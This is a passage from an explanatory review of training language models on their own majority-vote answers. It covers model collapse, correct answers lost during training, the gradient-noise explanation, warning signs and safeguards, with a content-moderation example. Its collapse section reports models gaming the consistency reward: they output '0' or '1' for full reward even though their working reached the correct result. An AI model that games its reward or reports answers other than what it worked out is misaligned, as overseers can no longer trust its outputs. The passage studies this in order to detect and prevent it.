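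Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) state a "model collapse" proposition about this reward in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. The model samples *n* answers to a question, and each sample earns 1 if it matches the most frequent answer and 0 otherwise. Let *y*\* be the model's most probable answer. According to the proposition, if training follows the gradient of the reward objective, the probability of *y*\* converges to 1, whether or not *y*\* is correct.

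When there are two possible answers and the leading one, with probability *q*, is the pseudo-label, the expected reward is *q*. Each training step widens the gap between the two answers' internal scores in proportion to *q*(1 − *q*). This is positive whenever *q* is between 0 and 1, so the leading answer keeps gaining probability, though more slowly as it nears certainty.

With a finite sample, the model's most likely answer can lose the vote by chance. If this happens early in training, a less likely answer can become the most likely one, and later training can entrench it.

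The paper's objective also penalizes moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has weight *λ* and the pseudo-label stays the same, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of that answer by *e*^(1/*λ*). With *λ* = 0.5, an answer that starts at 40% ends at about 83%. With *λ* = 0.01, it ends at almost exactly 100%. A strong penalty can therefore prevent complete certainty, but it also limits what the model can learn.

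The proposition considers each question separately and predicts that the model will settle on one answer to each, though those answers may differ and may be right. For the model to end up giving the *same* answer to every question, training on one question must affect its answers to others. This happens because all the questions update the same model. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) traces collapse to a direction of change that the training problems share. Removing that direction prevented collapse, and restoring it caused collapse again.

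### Two models that stopped answering the question

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers to DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems. They tested it on separate competition questions. Accuracy roughly doubled, peaking after about 400 to 600 training steps, and then fell sharply. The reward jumped at almost the same time as accuracy fell. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text and the final answer "1".

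The same model kept improving when the rewards came from true answers, so the length of training alone can't explain the collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed when it trained on its own majority answers to DAPO questions. Both collapses are examples of the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a metric further does harm.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues found a similar collapse on science questions in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). Qwen2.5-3B improved at first but got worse after about 500 steps. At step 846, one question asked how much sucrose to dissolve in 100 grams of water to reach a given concentration, and another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel. The model's working contained the right result for both, 68.4 grams and a formula for the speed. Its final answer to both was 0, and it received the full reward of 1 because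 all its sampled answers agreed.

The model could evidently still work out these answers, but training had led it to report something else. Anyone who read its working would have noticed this at once, but the problem didn't show in the reward, which was perfect.

### Correct answers that disappear one by one

A model can lose correct answers without collapsing to a single response. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems while three models trained with TTRL. Overall, 44.5% of the problems were reliably right from the start, 21.6% got worse, and only 0.7% counted as newly learned.

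The damage was greatest in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On MATH-500, the model got worse on 53.8% of problems and newly learned 0.2%, yet its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. It had become more consistent on problems it could already solve, which hid the losses elsewhere. On the problems the model ended up getting wrong, the correct answer had won about 58% of the early votes but almost never won by the last third of training.

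The same process could hide a loss in the running example. Suppose a model labels the 1,000 comments with the careful labeller's average skill. It flags 70 plain violations in 98% of its samples, 30 coded insults in 38%, and each of the 900 acceptable comments in 10%. Training the model on its own majority vote over many samples pushes it towards the label it already gives each comment most often. The table compares that outcome with a full collapse to "acceptable".

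| | Before training | Each comment settles on its majority label | Full collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain violations caught (of 70) | 68.6 | 70 | 0 |
| Coded insults caught (of 30) | 11.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Acceptable comments cleared (of 900) | 810 | 900 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 97.0% | 90.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Match with the model's own majority | 89.7% | 100% | 100% |

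In the middle column, accuracy rises by eight points and balanced accuracy doesn't change, but the model no longer catches any coded insults. Only a separate recall figure for those insults would show this.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

Training on majority answers still works surprisingly often, and Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) offer an explanation in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*. Each training step sums adjustments from many questions. In their measurements, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. One wrong pseudo-label therefore matters little unless many others push the model in the same direction.

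Suppose a training step uses 256 questions, and each pushes the model one unit in the same useful direction, for a total of 256 units. A quarter of the questions have wrong pseudo-labels, each of which also adds an error of four units. If the 64 errors point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel and add up to about 4 × √64 = 32 units. If they all point the same way, they add up to 4 × 64 = 256 units, which is as large as the useful push.

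More generally, *B* pushes of typical size *s* and average alignment *ρ* have a combined size of

*s* × √(*B*(1 + (*B* − 1)*ρ*)).

The term 1 + (*B* − 1)*ρ* is the one that, with different letters, reduced Kohli's nine language models to about two effective votes.

To test this, Wilson and colleagues compared the direction of the adjustment under different rewards with its direction under true answers. They used the cosine between the two, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. On five models from the Qwen and Llama families, the estimate for majority rewards was between 0.997 and 1.013, as the correction for sampling noise can push an estimate slightly above 1. The next table gives results for one of these models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

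| Reward | Rewards that are wrong | Cosine with true-answer training |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| True answers, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True answers, about 20% flipped according to response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True answers, about 30% flipped according to response length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

Random errors left the direction intact, but the same number of errors ruined it when they followed a shared rule.

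Training on some problems can also correct the majority answer on others. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base had a wrong majority answer on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps on other problems, 13 of the 66 had a correct majority, about three times as many as resampling without training would produce. This rate looks much higher than the 0.7% that Lin and colleagues found, probably in part because the two groups count differently. Lin and colleagues describe a learned problem as one that goes from zero to one, while Wilson and colleagues require only a change in the majority answer.

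The explanation fits the early gains better than the results of a long run. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model, for 20 steps, while the collapses above took hundreds. Even in 20 steps, rewards based on true answers raised the accuracy of the model's majority vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while majority rewards raised it only to 77.2%. Errors from different steps were also adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

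Batch size may matter too. Wilson and colleagues used 256 questions per step and estimate that the useful shared signal starts to dominate at about 37 to 50 questions. Shafayat and colleagues used 16, so errors may have cancelled out less in their experiment, although the threshold could differ for their model.

### What separates success from collapse

A model needs to be fairly good at a task already to benefit from training on its own majority answer. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. Rahman and colleagues found that majority rewards helped only models with extra training in mathematics. A Llama model also benefited once they had trained it on worked solutions, and it improved more if it had also been trained on about 52 billion tokens (word fragments)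 of mathematical text.

Evidence from Qwen models warrants some caution because earlier research found that these models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness. Some of their gains may therefore come from the training process itself.

The model's mistakes also need to differ from question to question. Training on an arithmetic slip in one problem and a misread diagram in another will push the model in different directions. But a moderation model that doesn't recognise a coded insult will make the same mistake wherever the insult appears, so training on its own answers will reinforce that mistake.

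The number and difficulty of the questions affect how soon a model collapses. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the model settled on one answer per question and its accuracy held up. They suggest that it ran out of things to learn before it could find a shortcut for all questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also finds that small datasets prevent collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, however, identifies a second, protective influence between problems, which can stop additional data from causing collapse.

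Easier questions also helped. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of DAPO and saw no collapse in three passes through it. They could choose that third without known answers by keeping the questions on which the model's samples agreed most. Choosing examples this way would be risky for moderation, because the samples might agree most on the coded insults that the model always misses.

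### Warning signs during training

Accuracy against the model's own majority answer can't reveal collapse, because it is the reward that training maximizes. Measuring it on new questions doesn't help, since a model that always answers "0" will match its own majority on those too.

| Measure | When the model is learning | When it is collapsing to one answer | Needs known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
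| Match with the model's own majority | Rises | Rises to nearly 100% | No |
| Accuracy on separate labelled questions | Rises | Falls | Yes |
| How often the majority answer to a question changes | Eventually falls | Eventually falls | No |
| Share of questions with the same majority answer | Stays near the true share | Rises towards 100% | No |

Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 labelled problems, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. At that point, the model was also close to its best on the other test sets. A set of this size will show a collapse, but a small decline could go unnoticed because the standard error is nearly four percentage points when accuracy is around 40%. Average accuracy can also hide losses, as it did for Lin and colleagues. A team should compare results on individual questions before and after training and, for a labelling task, check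 recall on each class.

In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 and found that the majority share rose much faster with pseudo-labels than with true answers. Accuracy stopped improving soon after the share reached its limit, at around step 125. A sudden rise is therefore a good reason to check the labelled questions. A high share doesn't prove there is a problem, because the share also settled at about 0.9 in the successful runs on easy DAPO problems. Rahman and colleagues advise against further training once the reward levels off and test accuracy is flat.

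Lin and colleagues track the "flip rate", the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. This rate rose while answers were competing and fell before test accuracy did. A falling flip rate can't by itself show whether the model settled on the right answer. Their system, TTRL-Guard, reduces rewards while the majority answer is unstable, gives a small reward to popular minority answers, and skips some updates once a contested question has settled. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%.

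Checking the diversity of majority answers across questions is an easy way to spot a full collapse. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the same answer to most of the 30 questions would be an obvious warning. The check is harder to use when one label really is much more common than the others. In the running example, the share of comments flagged falls from 17% to 7% as coded insults disappear from the flagged comments, but most of that fall comes from correcting false alarms.

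The variety of answers to a single question is a separate measure. Yang and colleagues give less weight to questions with very few different answers. Combined with a better voting method, this raised accuracy on AIME 2024 only from 22.1% to 23.5%. Training on the true answers to the same questions reached 62.7%. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama gave more varied responses than Qwen but learned less, because its reasoning often didn't support its answers.

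**Fixed pseudo-labels.** Another safeguard is to take the majority vote on each question before training and keep those labels throughout. A model that starts answering "1" to everything then loses reward on every question with a different stored label. Shafayat and colleagues found that this kept training stable and worked about as well as updating the labels. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were almost as accurate as fresh ones but provided much less of the useful adjustment. Fixed labels are probably safer for a long training run, but they preserve every mistake in the original vote.

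An external check can reject a wrong answer no matter how many samples agree on it. For example, a program can count the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5, and reject an answer of 30. Such checks don't have to be perfect. When Rahman and colleagues replaced 30% of the true answers with the model's most common wrong ones, most models learned almost as well as they did with all the true answers. At 50%, the Llama models did noticeably worse. No program can settle whether a comment is a coded insult, so a moderation team would need to have people who know the insults label some examples, and keep those examples out of training.
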